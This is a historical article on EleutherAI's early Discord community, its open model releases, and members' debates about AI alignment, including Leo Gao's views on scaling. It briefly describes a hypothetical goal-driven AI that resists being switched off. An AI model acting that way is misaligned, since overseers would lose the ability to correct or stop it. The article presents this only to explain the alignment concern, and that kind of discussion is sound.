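# AI alignment and open-source hacker culture in EleutherAI's early Discord community, 2020–2021

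## What was EleutherAI's Discord server, and how did it begin?

EleutherAI is an AI research group that began in July 2020 as a chat server. Its first members were volunteers in several countries, most of whom had never met. They wanted to build their own version of GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI had just made, and give it away. Their models never reached GPT-3's size, but by February 2022 they had published a large collection of training text and four language models, the last of which was for a time the largest open one in the world. EleutherAI has since become a non-profit institute with 15 staff. According to its website, they still do most of their work on a public Discord server.

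Many of the early members believed both that powerful AI could be extremely dangerous and that outsiders should be able to have copies of the models companies were building, run them and study how they worked inside. Elsewhere, people who held one of these views tended not to hold the other.

### GPT-3 and the ideas around it

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. During training, the program guesses the next word in a passage, and a procedure compares the guess with the actual word and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that word slightly more likely. After hundreds of billions of words, these numbers, called weights or parameters, hold everything the model has learned. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. When its input began with a few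 worked examples of a task, GPT-3 often completed the next one correctly, though nobody had trained it specifically for that task.

OpenAI did not publish the weights. In June 2020 it began giving selected users access to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another over the internet. Users send text to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and return a continuation. This lets the company see what people do with its model, charge them for it and cut off their access. A publisher that releases weights openly gives up this control. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, study its internals and retrain it for other purposes, and the publisher cannot recall the copies.

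GPT-3 worked much as GPT-2 had and differed mainly in size, which is why people talked so much about "scaling" that summer. Earlier in 2020, researchers at OpenAI had reported that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as the model, its training data and the computation used to train it grow. Each tenfold increase reduces the error by roughly the same proportion, so researchers can use measurements on small models to forecast how larger, unbuilt ones will perform. People who took these "scaling laws" at face value drew the exciting conclusion that anybody with enough chips could have a GPT-3, and the alarming one that much more capable systems would follow soon.

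The alarm was about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, gave an example in an interview with the Open Source Initiative. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It will go through the wall and over the cat, because nobody included walls or cats in its goal. It will also resist being switched off, because it can't bring coffee when it is off. Leahy said this requires neither consciousness nor a will to live. He and many others in the group thought the same behaviour could be fatal in a system more capable than the people trying to stop it.

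In the same interview Leahy described the founders as "bored hackers", using the word in its original sense rather than for people who break into computers. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who became one of the group's leading figures, called herself a hacker in the same sense, one who enjoys "the intellectual challenge of creatively overcoming limitations of software systems". She wrote this for the retrospective that EleutherAI (2021) published on its first anniversary, a post full of memes and jokes about geese. Its tone is decent evidence that to members, hacking meant trying something absurdly ambitious because it would be fun if it worked.

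EleutherAI worked on Discord, a chat service that first became popular among video game players. A Discord "server" is a community's private or public space, divided into channels that each hold one running conversation. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by five members, describes how the group used its server. Anyone could join, and there was no formal membership beyond taking part. Some channels were for general talk and others for particular projects, and newcomers could read all of them except a few reserved for moderators and administrators. Members seldom used voice or video calls, so nearly all of the group's work was recorded in searchable text. The paper compares the server to a laboratory where any passer-by can walk in and listen. It also lists drawbacks: volunteers drifted away from work they had promised to do, and outsiders could take an idea from a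 channel and publish it first. Phang and colleagues were writing two years after the founding, when these customs were established, but by their account the group had been open from the start.

### The student who did not release GPT-2

A year before the server existed, Leahy had tried on his own to rebuild a model that OpenAI was withholding. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release the full version, citing the danger that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and fake accounts. It instead released smaller versions, one with 117 million parameters and, some months later, one with 345 million.

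Many in the field suspected that OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was a publicity stunt. Jeremy Howard took the worry more seriously in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He reasoned that because the new model had about ten times as many parameters as the one before it, OpenAI's claim had to be that a jump in scale could do harm before the wider community had time to think about it. He noted that OpenAI did not claim to be confident of this and had called its decision "an experiment". Meanwhile, an article had begged OpenAI to open-source the model, and The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* responded by challenging the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

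Leahy was then an undergraduate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) wrote that he had taught himself machine learning in his free time and spent about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, rebuilding the full model from OpenAI's paper. The project cost him 600 to 800 euros. Computing would have been the expensive part, but a Google programme for researchers lent him TPUs, chips designed for training neural networks, for free. Whenever he ran short, he told the people in charge, and to his surprise they usually gave him more. He trained the model for about a week on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. He announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

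Leahy (2019) explained his reasons for publishing in a separate and much longer essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, posted the same day, 6 June. *A junior student cracked an incredible AI model on his own* (Wen Geng, 2019) summarised the argument for Chinese readers that month. It said that people should stop fearing machine-made fake news and face it by making the public aware of the problem, then looking for remedies. Leahy did not expect software to do this for them. He wrote that a program that sorts trustworthy text from fake text would only shift people's trust from their own judgement to the program. Wen Geng also reported a simpler motive, irritation at OpenAI's secrecy, along with the old hacker slogan that information should be free. Leahy opened the essay, however, by asking for counter-arguments and promising to change course if he received a good one.

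Several people accepted Leahy's offer. Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked with him for about an hour. Their manner impressed him, and he learned that OpenAI had debated the decision far more than its announcement suggested. Clark told him about possible misuses and about how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy still meant to publish. He changed his mind after talking with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

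The argument that persuaded Leahy was consistent with almost everything he had said about GPT-2. This model might be harmless, but someday somebody will build a truly dangerous one and will need to be able to withhold it. Careers and market share depend on being first, so a researcher who delays loses out unless the whole field has learned to respect such delays, including those that later look unnecessary. The field needs this custom before anyone builds a dangerous model. A student who overrides a developer's caution makes the custom slightly less likely to develop, even if he is right that the caution was misplaced. On 13 June, Leahy published this reasoning in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* and did not release the weights. He added that he stood by most of his first essay.

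This is a good argument, but if outsiders should defer even to mistaken safety concerns, they will also defer to a company that withholds a model for commercial reasons and cites safety. Deference only works as long as the people asking for it are sincere. Leahy had just met three of them and liked them, which made it easy for him to believe they were.

Leahy gave up almost nothing, much less than he had first supposed. In *Addendum*, a note of the same day, Leahy (2019) conceded that his copy was far weaker than the original. On three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where a lower score is better, OpenAI's model scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 and his scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He thought his model less dangerous than even the 117-million-parameter version that OpenAI had already published. His first tests were flawed because he had let training text leak into the test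 text, and Wen Geng's article had repeated his early claim that the two models wrote about equally well. Replying to a comment, Leahy called the decision "mostly symbolic", though he believed that the fault was easy to fix and that his weights might save somebody else a good deal of computation. The episode shows that people he had expected to be hostile could argue him out of a public commitment, but it is little evidence of what he would have done with a working copy.

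The copy had the right number of parameters and was trained with at least as much hardware as the original, but it failed because OpenAI's paper had left out details such as the training settings and the exact make-up of the data. Anyone who wanted to repeat GPT-3 from its paper would face the same gaps at a hundred times the scale.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, as the last step of what it now described as a staged release. It reported that readers in a Cornell University survey had rated the full model's texts 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest version. This suggested that the last step added little risk. OpenAI also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. Its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the model's output, which OpenAI considered too low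 a rate for the detector to be used alone. In nine months, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark's later view that the affair showed how a person can be right about what is coming and still have a poor chance of predicting when. Willison noted that training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch by then cost about 20 dollars.

### From "LibreAI" to EleutherAI

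In the summer of 2020, during the pandemic lockdowns, Leahy was passing time on a Discord server owned by Shawn Presser, a machine-learning developer. He came across a paper that made it seem almost possible to train models of GPT-3's size, and he suggested, half joking, that they do it. Leo Gao, who used the handle bmk, replied "this but unironically", meaning that they should actually try. EleutherAI's retrospective and Leahy's interview with the Open Source Initiative give nearly identical accounts of this exchange, and in both, nobody expected to get very far.

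The plan was fairly realistic because Leahy still had access to Google's chips. In the first days of the project, he told a newcomer who wondered about the cost that he could in theory use up to 2,048 TPU cores, though so many were seldom free at once. He later said that of the three things a large model needs, data is a nuisance and engineering is hard, but computing power is what stops people. This group of amateurs happened to start with some. In his newsletter, *Import AI 253*, Clark (2021), who had by then left OpenAI, found it "quite mysterious" that Google supplied computation for copies of GPT-3 without fully acknowledging it. He wrote that EleutherAI had at least published its reasons, so he could read them even where he disagreed.

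The conversation soon filled the text-generation channels on Presser's server, and the group moved to its own server, called LibreAI. Later accounts date the move to either 3 July or 7 July 2020. The second date is better supported, because EleutherAI wrote in its retrospective, posted on 7 July 2021, that the server had opened exactly a year earlier. The group was renamed within weeks. Leahy called a vote on the new name, but it drew good suggestions and few votes, so he announced the choice himself. A member called goolulusaurs had suggested EleutherAI, from *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI counts three founders, Leahy, Gao and Sid Black, whose messages in the retrospective are mostly about how miserable it was to get the training code to run.

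The work was miserable because a model of GPT-3's size did not fit on one chip. At two bytes each, its 175 billion weights fill 350 gigabytes, far more than any chip could hold in 2020, so the programmers had to split the model across chips and keep the pieces in step. Speeding up training is easier when each chip can hold a copy of the model and process a different share of the text. Splitting the model on TPUs meant using Mesh TensorFlow, a Google software library that few people outside the company understood, and Black welcomed one new arrival to its "wastelands". The group called its code, and later its models, GPT-Neo. The stated aim on the project's early web page, EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo*, was to copy a model of GPT-3's size and release it to the public for free. EleutherAI's official justification, given in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, was that such a model would make more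 safety research possible.

### The releases

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July 2020 | The LibreAI server opens |
| 1 January 2021 | The paper on the Pile, the group's 825 GiB collection of English text, appears online |
| 2 January 2021 | EleutherAI announces its agreement with CoreWeave |
| 21 March 2021 | GPT-Neo, in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| June 2021 | GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters |
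| 9 February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters |

Members started with the Pile because a model needs text to train on, and OpenAI had neither released its training data nor described it in detail. They spent months gathering scientific papers, medical abstracts, Wikipedia, chat logs and filtered web pages. EleutherAI now dates the collection to the end of 2020, while the retrospective gives New Year's Day as the paper's release date.

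CoreWeave was a cloud company that rented out GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI training runs, and its offer made a full copy of GPT-3 look feasible. Biderman told the whole server the terms. CoreWeave would lend enough chips to train a model of that size, and in return EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Neither side would pay the other. In his interview, Leahy remembered the deal slightly differently, as free computing in exchange for help testing and debugging new hardware. Both accounts may be true, but Biderman's dates from the time of the deal.

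A worldwide chip shortage then delayed CoreWeave's machines, and the models that made EleutherAI known came out of that delay. The two GPT-Neo models were trial runs on Google's TPUs. The group had left them on its hard drives for months because it believed nobody would care about such small models, and it was surprised when people downloaded them more than 100,000 times. GPT-J also used spare TPU time. Ben Wang wrote new, simpler code for it, and training took about five weeks (InfoQ, 2021). Wang told members of the server that GPT-J performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, one of the smaller versions of that model.

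The day of GPT-J's release is uncertain. Wang's Discord announcement links to a blog post by his colleague Aran Komatsuzaki with the date 4 June 2021 in its web address. Other accounts give 9 June, and Clark was already discussing the model on 14 June. *GPT-J-6B* (Wang and Komatsuzaki, 2021), the model's official description, gives May as the month in its requested citation, probably because they finished the work then.

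CoreWeave's cluster was ready in the second half of 2021, and the group used it to train GPT-NeoX-20B. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI recalled that it had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, around 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. But the model kept improving, so the group continued to 400 billion. It announced the model a week before publishing the weights. GPT-NeoX-20B had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters, and EleutherAI never trained the full-sized copy it had set out to make.

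### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly everything known about the server's early life comes from people who were on it. The two official retrospectives are detailed and quote messages from the time, but their writers were celebrating and chose which messages to quote. Interviews are the best source on motives, but most are with Leahy, who gave several of them after he had founded a company and had reason to keep his account consistent with his later position. The transcripts are also poor. In the one from the Open Source Initiative, "Payton's" seems to stand for "patents", and Leahy cannot recall whether the Pile drew on 20 datasets or 40. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038*, from 2021, opens with a warning that neither the host nor Leahy has revised the text. Threads on LessWrong, the forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared, preserve objections from outsiders,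 who were often sharp but seldom knew what had happened inside the server, and who mostly shared the forum's worries already. An unofficial copy of the server's chat logs also circulates online. It is the source closest to the events, since people wrote the messages without later readers in mind, but nobody vouches for its completeness, most speakers appear under handles, and a reader who was not there often cannot tell jokes from plans. Using the logs also raises a question of fairness. EleutherAI itself decided against putting Discord conversations into the Pile, partly because the people who wrote them might not expect or want to find them in a public dataset.

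## Who joined the server, and what did they want?

Few of the people who joined in 2020 came from academic machine learning. Phang and colleagues, five members writing in 2022, remember mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. By their account, these people wanted a model like GPT-3 to be public for both a hacker's reason and a safety researcher's reason: anyone could use it for research, and no company could hide its dangers. Individual members' accounts of themselves are more mixed. Several wanted GPT-3 and couldn't get it, some were frightened of what would come after it, and a good many seem to have stayed because it was lockdown and they liked the people there.

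The most useful statements are in the July 2021 retrospective, for which ten members each wrote a paragraph about their year. It was a birthday post, so the members didn't complain about each other, but it is early testimony, written before Leahy founded a company and before the group became an institute.

### The builders

Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer, heard of the project in August 2020 during a discussion of a research paper on a different Discord server. He called himself "one of the salty people" still waiting for access to GPT-3, and he was curious how a "rag-tag discord server" could dare to copy it. He watched from a distance for a while and decided that they might manage it. Two years later, in the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *Episode 3*, Leahy admitted to the same frustration. He said that of course they had all been sad to have no access, "because GPT is cool."

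Other people came for the company and the group's boldness. A friend introduced Stella Biderman to the server in the summer of 2020, hoping it would lift her out of a depression, and she wrote that it did. She liked that members didn't stop to ask "who am I to try to do this". Jason Phang, a doctoral student at New York University, called EleutherAI "an AI hacking lab" and was struck by how fast it moved. Somebody would read a new paper and soon be running a full-scale experiment on it. One channel was named #speedrun, the gamers' word for finishing a game as quickly as possible.

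Credentials mattered little. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, joined about five months before the anniversary as a lurker, someone who reads without posting. By the time he wrote his paragraph, he had helped with the early code of GPT-NeoX, written papers and taken over the website. Laurence Golding, a web developer, found the server through a Reddit post and spent the next month scraping and processing data. Janko Prester, who designed user interfaces, found that machine-learning engineers despise JavaScript, the language of web pages, but still need someone to write it. Horace He, who builds software for AI researchers, saw both established researchers and undergraduates offer to help. Those who stayed, he wrote, had nothing in common except "an interest in pushing AI research forward". He meant this as praise, but many people on LessWrong would have considered that interest the problem.

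Some of the most productive builders wrote a lot of code but left little explanation. On 2 January 2021 Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide began rebuilding AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Their channel attracted so many biologists and chemists that by June the group had moved to its own server. Ben Wang, who wrote the code for GPT-J, speaks in the retrospective only to announce the model. Neither he nor Phil Wang describes a philosophy behind his work there.

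Katherine Crowson, who posts as RiversHaveWings, devised a hack that let OpenAI's image models draw nearly anything a user described. On 19 July 2021 OpenAI published several diffusion models, programs that make a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. OpenAI had trained them on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Citing OpenAI's description of the models, EleutherAI wrote that the company was willing to release them only because they could draw nothing outside ImageNet's categories. Crowson got around this limit in six days by using CLIP, another OpenAI model, which scores how well a picture matches a caption, to steer the noise removal towards whatever the user had typed. People could run the modified system from a web browser without spending millions on training.

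EleutherAI told this story with delight ("The hacker known as EleutherAI had struck again"). Crowson fit Biderman's definition of a hacker exactly, having creatively overcome a limitation of a software system. OpenAI had relied on that limitation when it judged the release safe. EleutherAI's account doesn't suggest that anyone on the server saw this as a reason to hesitate.

Others wanted models that could write stories. Programs that write fiction with a player were among the first popular uses of GPT-3, and they had demanding customers. Wes Brown, who had a background in high-performance computing, was looking for an alternative to existing programs when he found GPT-Neo's 2.7-billion-parameter model and got it running on a small Nvidia computer. That led him to Anlatan, whose storytelling product, NovelAI, used EleutherAI's models, and then to helping with the network that connected CoreWeave's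 chips for GPT-NeoX-20B. He described himself as "a big believer in open models". He belongs to the second wave, since GPT-Neo came out in March 2021.

### The worried

Janus, a pseudonymous writer, also started from fiction. By a later account, an old school friend introduced them to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and they spent hundreds of hours with it, at first through a text adventure game called AI Dungeon. They then built Loom, a writing tool that turns a story into a branching tree. At each point, the writer picks which of several machine-written continuations to follow, as *Astral Codex Ten*, a blog popular with rationalists, explained in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*. Anyone who does this for long learns a good deal about how the model behaves, and Janus brought that knowledge to alignment research.

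According to the wiki page *Janus*, Janus first appeared on EleutherAI's server in 2020 and was an administrator there. The page also describes Janus as "a two-faced hyperobject interning as a human being", so it is not an entirely serious source. But EleutherAI published one of Janus's AI-generated pictures in July 2021, so Janus was around by then.

Leahy was the most vocal of the members who worried about advanced AI, and he had been worried before the server existed. In 2019, an AI risk researcher talked him out of releasing his version of GPT-2. He was open about having other motives. He told the Open Source Initiative that in his heart he just wanted "to science all the time", build everything and let politicians sort out what to do with it, though he thought this a terrible principle for a scientist to act on. Readers who saw only his paragraph in the 2021 retrospective would take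 him for one of the builders. It doesn't mention alignment, and is about friendship, hope and what a small group of ambitious friends could do when everyone told them they were powerless.

Leo Gao is just as hard to classify. He was first author on the Pile paper, so he was about as much a builder as anyone. He also compared EleutherAI's work to the Manhattan Project, but with five orders of magnitude less money, "random nobodies from the internet" for staff and five Soviet Unions to race against. In his version, "atmospheric ignition is the default". Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but had calculated that it wouldn't. Gao was joking, but the joke depends on expecting advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless people prevent it.

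AI_WAIFU was another regular in such discussions. EleutherAI has linked the handle to Curtis Huebner, who in 2023 became one of the three people running the institute. The retrospectives quote AI_WAIFU only from early 2022, so they give little indication of when Huebner arrived. Kyle McDonell co-wrote the group's 2021 toolkit for testing language models and the paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, but neither retrospective includes a statement of his motives.

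Visitors also came from LessWrong. The best known was Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, who joined within about a week of the opening, after Shawn Presser had mentioned the project on Twitter. Sid Black welcomed him to the "tensorflow mesh wastelands". *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his essay on GPT-3, shows what interested him. Most people, including Gwern, had expected the gains from size to tail off, but they hadn't. He thought neural networks acquired new abilities as they grew, and that GPT-3 was early proof. When he arrived, the group was talking about a model with a trillion parameters, and he doubted that one would be worth the trouble if they kept to the ordinary design.

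Some members, but not all, had both motives. Leahy and Gao had them from the start, and Purohit acquired the second on the server. For Biderman, Phang, He and Hallahan, the 2021 statements show only the pleasure of building. That doesn't mean they were indifferent to the dangers, since Leahy's paragraph doesn't show concern about them either.

Several people now associated with EleutherAI played no part in this period. Hailey Schoelkopf met Biderman in mid-2022 through BigScience, an international project to train an open model. Nora Belrose joined after a friend told her about research in a channel that Biderman opened later that year. TurnTrout and Quintin Pope, who both write about alignment, contributed only to the second retrospective. In that retrospective Belrose, who wasn't there at the beginning, clearly combined concern for alignment with support for open models. She wrote that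 too many people who care about alignment think open models are bad for the world, that she strongly disagreed, and that she was glad EleutherAI had been "pro-openness from the very beginning".

### How the server worked

Phang and colleagues report that membership was so informal that many people never worked on a project and just kept turning up to talk. The server had few general channels, so conversations were chaotic, with several going on at once. Phang and colleagues came to think this was useful because people kept overhearing other conversations.

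Projects grew out of conversations on the server. Typically, a member would read a new paper, have an idea and try something small alone. If it looked promising, they recruited volunteers from the channel and asked to use some of the group's chips. A larger project might get its own channel, where anyone curious could follow the work and sometimes contribute a fix. Finished work was announced to the whole server. Phang and colleagues say they saw people with no research experience and little background in computer science go from newcomers to project leaders within weeks. This evidence is anecdotal, as they acknowledge, but Hallahan's five months are consistent with it.

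The server had some hierarchy, which embarrassed its founders. In the first days, Leahy gave almost all the helpers permission to edit channels. He soon decided this was irresponsible, restricted editing to himself, and asked whether he should also remove the helpers' powers to delete and mute. Gao jokingly suggested reserving those powers for an "Inner Cabal", and Leahy replied that they weren't starting that so early. Presser, who had more experience running a server, then warned that anyone with too much power could permanently destroy it. Leahy conceded that he was too trusting and should probably take back more powers.

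The training of GPT-NeoX-20B in late 2021 was the largest example of this way of working, and it shows both the good and the bad. The members ran their final checks, nobody objected, and they started training, but they had forgotten to plan for storage. They wanted to keep copies of the partly trained model from many stages so that researchers could later study how it had learned, and the disk was too small to hold them all. Restarting seemed riskier than carrying on, so they agreed to empty the disk by hand from time to time. EleutherAI admits that they forgot more than once, and each time the run crashed.

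They had also left the progress charts for their largest model public on a website, without telling anyone, to see how closely "bored nerds with nothing better to do" were following them. As far as they could tell, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of 4chan, a message board with a reputation for abuse and pranks. The other users there ignored the find for more than a week, until they came across the run again on 18 November 2021. Soon people were asking about the model. A company would have called this a leak, but here it is a fair example of what "public by default" meant in practice. Anyone who looked could find the information, whether or not the group had decided to tell people about it.

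Other groups that called themselves open were less public than EleutherAI. Phang and colleagues point out that BigScience worked in a private, invitation-only chat, and that LAION, which collects images for training, had a second, closed server for research that was not ready to show. They concede that although EleutherAI could think hard before it published a model, nobody could vet every remark in a public channel, so it had to trust members to be careful about what they said.

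The other drawback was that nobody could make the volunteers do anything. When people asked Leahy for a release date, he warned that every such question pushed it back a week, and added that everybody had day jobs. After he left EleutherAI, he compared running it to herding cats who were the smartest people one had ever met and also had "crippling ADHD". Volunteers would work late into the night on something interesting but would not reliably fix a dull bug, and once lockdowns ended they had other things to do in the evenings.

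### Jokes

Jokes held these people together, but they also make the record hard to interpret. In April 2021, EleutherAI announced as a joke that it was renaming itself GooseAI to work on a Goose-Oriented Object Search Engine. Less than a year later, CoreWeave and Anlatan opened a real service for running language models at goose.ai, and EleutherAI took credit for having "memed" it into existence. The group had begun when Gao took a joke of Leahy's seriously, so members had reason to think that a joke might turn into a plan. Some members couldn't tell what was a joke. One asked whether Jürgen Schmidhuber, a well-known computer scientist, was a German philosopher the server had made up.

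Phang and colleagues think that because people associate Discord with games, researchers there more readily admit that an experiment failed or share a half-supported guess. The casual tone also let people talk about extinction without sounding like preachers. A member called Zermelane found the server "an unexpectedly terrifying place" because people would be chatting about some practical problem, a good test result would come in, and they would banter "just as happily" about how AI was going to take the Earth apart. AI_WAIFU used catgirls as the unit of good in a proposal for how an agent could compare finite and infinite amounts of good.

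Sceptics can read the server's banter about AI danger as a sign that nobody really believed in it, while sympathisers can read it as gallows humour. Gao's later work on alignment at OpenAI suggests that his jokes were gallows humour, but we can't tell for members who left behind only a handle and some jokes.

### Was alignment respected there?

In an interview after he had founded Conjecture, his alignment company, Leahy claimed that EleutherAI had deliberately made a place where machine-learning researchers felt at home and where alignment was "high status". He suggested that researchers elsewhere saw alignment as an odd worry of a few people in Berkeley. He said they would listen to EleutherAI because its members trained models themselves and so had "street cred". He knew professors, he said, who had come to the server for the discussions of scaling and become convinced that alignment mattered.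 Of five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI, he counted four who had gone into alignment, though he did not call the effort a resounding success.

The story is plausible given how the server worked. A newcomer who wanted to train something in 2020 needed chips, and the chips came through Leahy. The people newcomers most wanted to impress were largely the ones who talked about alignment, and with so few channels, those conversations were hard to miss. Evidence from the time also shows that Leahy was trying to do this. *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts* includes a two-hour panel titled "AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm", which *Machine Learning Street Talk*, a show for people in the field, published on 2 November 2020. The server was only four months old then, so he did not invent this aim later to excuse the releases.

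EleutherAI's own accounts conflict on whether the whole group shared this aim. In July 2021 it wrote that safety research "was always a primary motivation". Two years later, in *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, it recalled that many core members had thought alignment important but that "it was not the primary focus". They had mainly discussed it in one channel while they worked on other things. The second account is more believable because it is less flattering and fits what the group produced. By its first anniversary, EleutherAI had published the Pile, two GPT-Neo models and GPT-J, and it counted one forum post as its first contribution to alignment research. The second account also places a "pronounced uptick" in conversations about safety in early 2022, after the server had made its name.

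Leahy could still be right, since people can respect a subject without spending much time on it. Purohit's account supports his claim, because Purohit arrived without an interest in alignment and acquired one. He had joined because he wanted GPT-3. A year later he wrote that, thanks to the server's general interest in alignment, he had begun to focus on AI safety "for the first time in my life" and now saw how real the danger was. He wrote this before Leahy made his claim publicly, so he was not responding to it.

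But it is one case. Purohit wrote it for a celebration, in a paragraph that also thanks friends from the server for helping him find his first stable job, and he doesn't say what focusing on safety involved. He might have come across the subject anyway, since many people were thinking about it that year because of GPT-3. We can't tell from his account how many others read the same channels and enjoyed the jokes without turning to safety. Of the ten members who wrote about their year, only Purohit and Gao mention alignment or safety, and Gao, who was already interested, just lists it among the topics of conversation.

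The rest of Leahy's evidence is weaker. He did not name the professors, so nobody can ask them. If his four core members included himself and Gao, as seems likely, then at least one of them already took the danger seriously before the server existed and was not persuaded there. As late as July 2021, the retrospective included an alignment joke with a caption calling it hilarious to "the three people that know what FDT is". FDT is functional decision theory, an account of rational choice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The writers were exaggerating, but they evidently expected most readers not to get the joke.

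## What did members discuss in the alignment channels?

According to an unofficial copy of the chat logs, the server had a channel named #alignment-general by mid-July 2020, about a week after it opened. When a newcomer asked whether the group would release its model, Sid Black answered that most members seemed keen on a full release, though they hadn't settled exactly how, and pointed the newcomer to that channel. So members were already treating the release as an alignment question, although they didn't have a model yet.

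Alignment also came up in the main channel, mostly in jokes. In the first week, another newcomer asked if everybody was "working together to replace the humans, da?" and Black replied, "you got it". Members also had GPT-3 write horror stories about the group, including one with an ethics committee whose name stood for "Preserve/Obliviate/Modify". A member proposed a channel for it, then added that the server shouldn't have too many channels. Zermelane found this mixture of shop talk and doom terrifying. Gao's Manhattan Project joke is another example of it.

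### Gao's post on scaling

The best evidence of what members believed in the first year is Leo Gao's long post *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (leogao, 2021), published on LessWrong on 2 June 2021, a few days before GPT-J came out. Gao had noticed that people on the server had picked up a lot of unwritten knowledge about large language models, and that alignment researchers elsewhere might not have it. A month later EleutherAI presented the post as a summary of many of the group's ideas so far, but Gao said it definitely didn't represent everyone on the server. He called it mostly intuition and expected experiments to prove it wrong within a year. He also wondered whether the subject was an infohazard, true information that does harm by spreading, but decided that the GPT-3 paper had already spread it.

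Gao began with a program that predicts text perfectly. Because people write about things that happen, it would have to model whatever caused the writing, including the writers. He saw that an imperfect predictor could get by with modeling much less. A model of Wikipedia, for example, could learn only which words tend to follow which. It could instead represent sunsets, geese and cups of coffee, along with the people who look at them and write articles. In principle, it could even simulate every particle on Earth and read off the articles. All three would produce the same text, and for Wikipedia alone the word-level model would take by far the least computation.

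That changes as the data becomes more varied. If somebody adds tweets to the encyclopaedia articles, the word-level model has to relearn almost everything because the two look so different. A model that represents people can reuse most of what it has, since people write both. Gao compared this to predicting coin tosses. A random number generator is enough for heads or tails, but simulating the coin may be easier if the model has to predict a high-definition video of the toss. He expected varied data to push models towards human concepts, and he suggested adding text in many languages, video or automatically generated proofs. Gao was first author on the Pile paper, so the theory favoured his own work, and he admitted that there was little experimental evidence for any of it.

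Gao thought two models could give the same answers without being equally safe. He based this on an idea known on the forum as alignment by default: if a model forms its own concept of what people value, researchers might be able to find that concept and use it. A model that wrote just as well without such a concept would help people build powerful systems but give them nothing to align those systems with, which he called the worst case. He also expected such a model to fail without warning. As models grew, he thought, nearly anything a tester typed would resemble something in the training text, so the model would seem to understand everything until the world changed enough, possibly because of an AI that somebody had built from it.

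The scaling laws can't hold forever. The measured trend continues towards zero error, but some error must remain because nobody can predict exactly what another person will write. Gao looked at what training rewards to guess how far size alone could take such a model before the trend ended.

During training, the model gives each possible next word a probability. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was 1 in 2, and 10 bits if it was 1 in 1,024. The penalty doesn't depend on how important the word is. A missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a page but add only a few bits, while bad grammar adds bits in every sentence. Gao therefore expected models to master grammar long before they became factually accurate. In an extreme case, a model might memorise the name of every town on Earth,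 and learn to make typos exactly as people do, before it got any better at logic.

In his weak scenario, models never get past this stage, either because each improvement costs more than the last until people give up or because the network's design can't support reasoning at all. Language models then never become dangerous enough to need aligning. In his strong scenario, the scaling laws hold until only the unavoidable error is left. Reasoning barely improves while the model learns the trivia, possibly over many tenfold increases, and then improves quickly once nothing easier remains to learn. People would get hardly any warning from the overall error, though tests of particular skills would show a large change. Gao thought GPT-3 was already confusing people in this way, with some taking its flawless language for superintelligence and others dismissing it because it reasoned like a three-year-old.

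Gao gave the strong scenario "a fairly good chance" and thought it might take only a few more tenfold increases in model size. One reason was that people who bet that neural networks could never do something had usually lost. Larger models also learned more from each example, which had surprised him. And GPT-3's output became much more coherent when a person picked the best of a few samples. Picking one sample out of eight supplies only about three bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no choices. If so little information helped so much, a training objective that rewarded coherence might help enormously, and Gao was relieved that nobody had got one to work. Companies later got much of their models' reasoning ability from an extra stage of training that rewards correct answers, which supports this worry. Gao wrote that if the strong scenario came true, "we're probably screwed if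 we don't plan for it", and perhaps even if we did.

### What Gao wanted to try

Gao wanted a system that behaved well enough to help people solve the rest of the alignment problem. He didn't expect any of his four research proposals to align a superhuman system directly.

| Proposal | How it would work | Gao's opinion | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract human values | Find the model's internal concept of what people value and use it to train another system | Interesting and risky, with roughly a 10 per cent chance | Extract a model of something very simple |
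| Imitate people | Have the model act as Einstein at 1,000 times the speed, or as a team of people | People have flaws too, but it may be the best option left | Find prompts that make GPT-3 act reliably like a person |
| Amplify people | Combine human judgement with models that imitate people | Cautiously optimistic | Try it with GPT-3 on a toy task |
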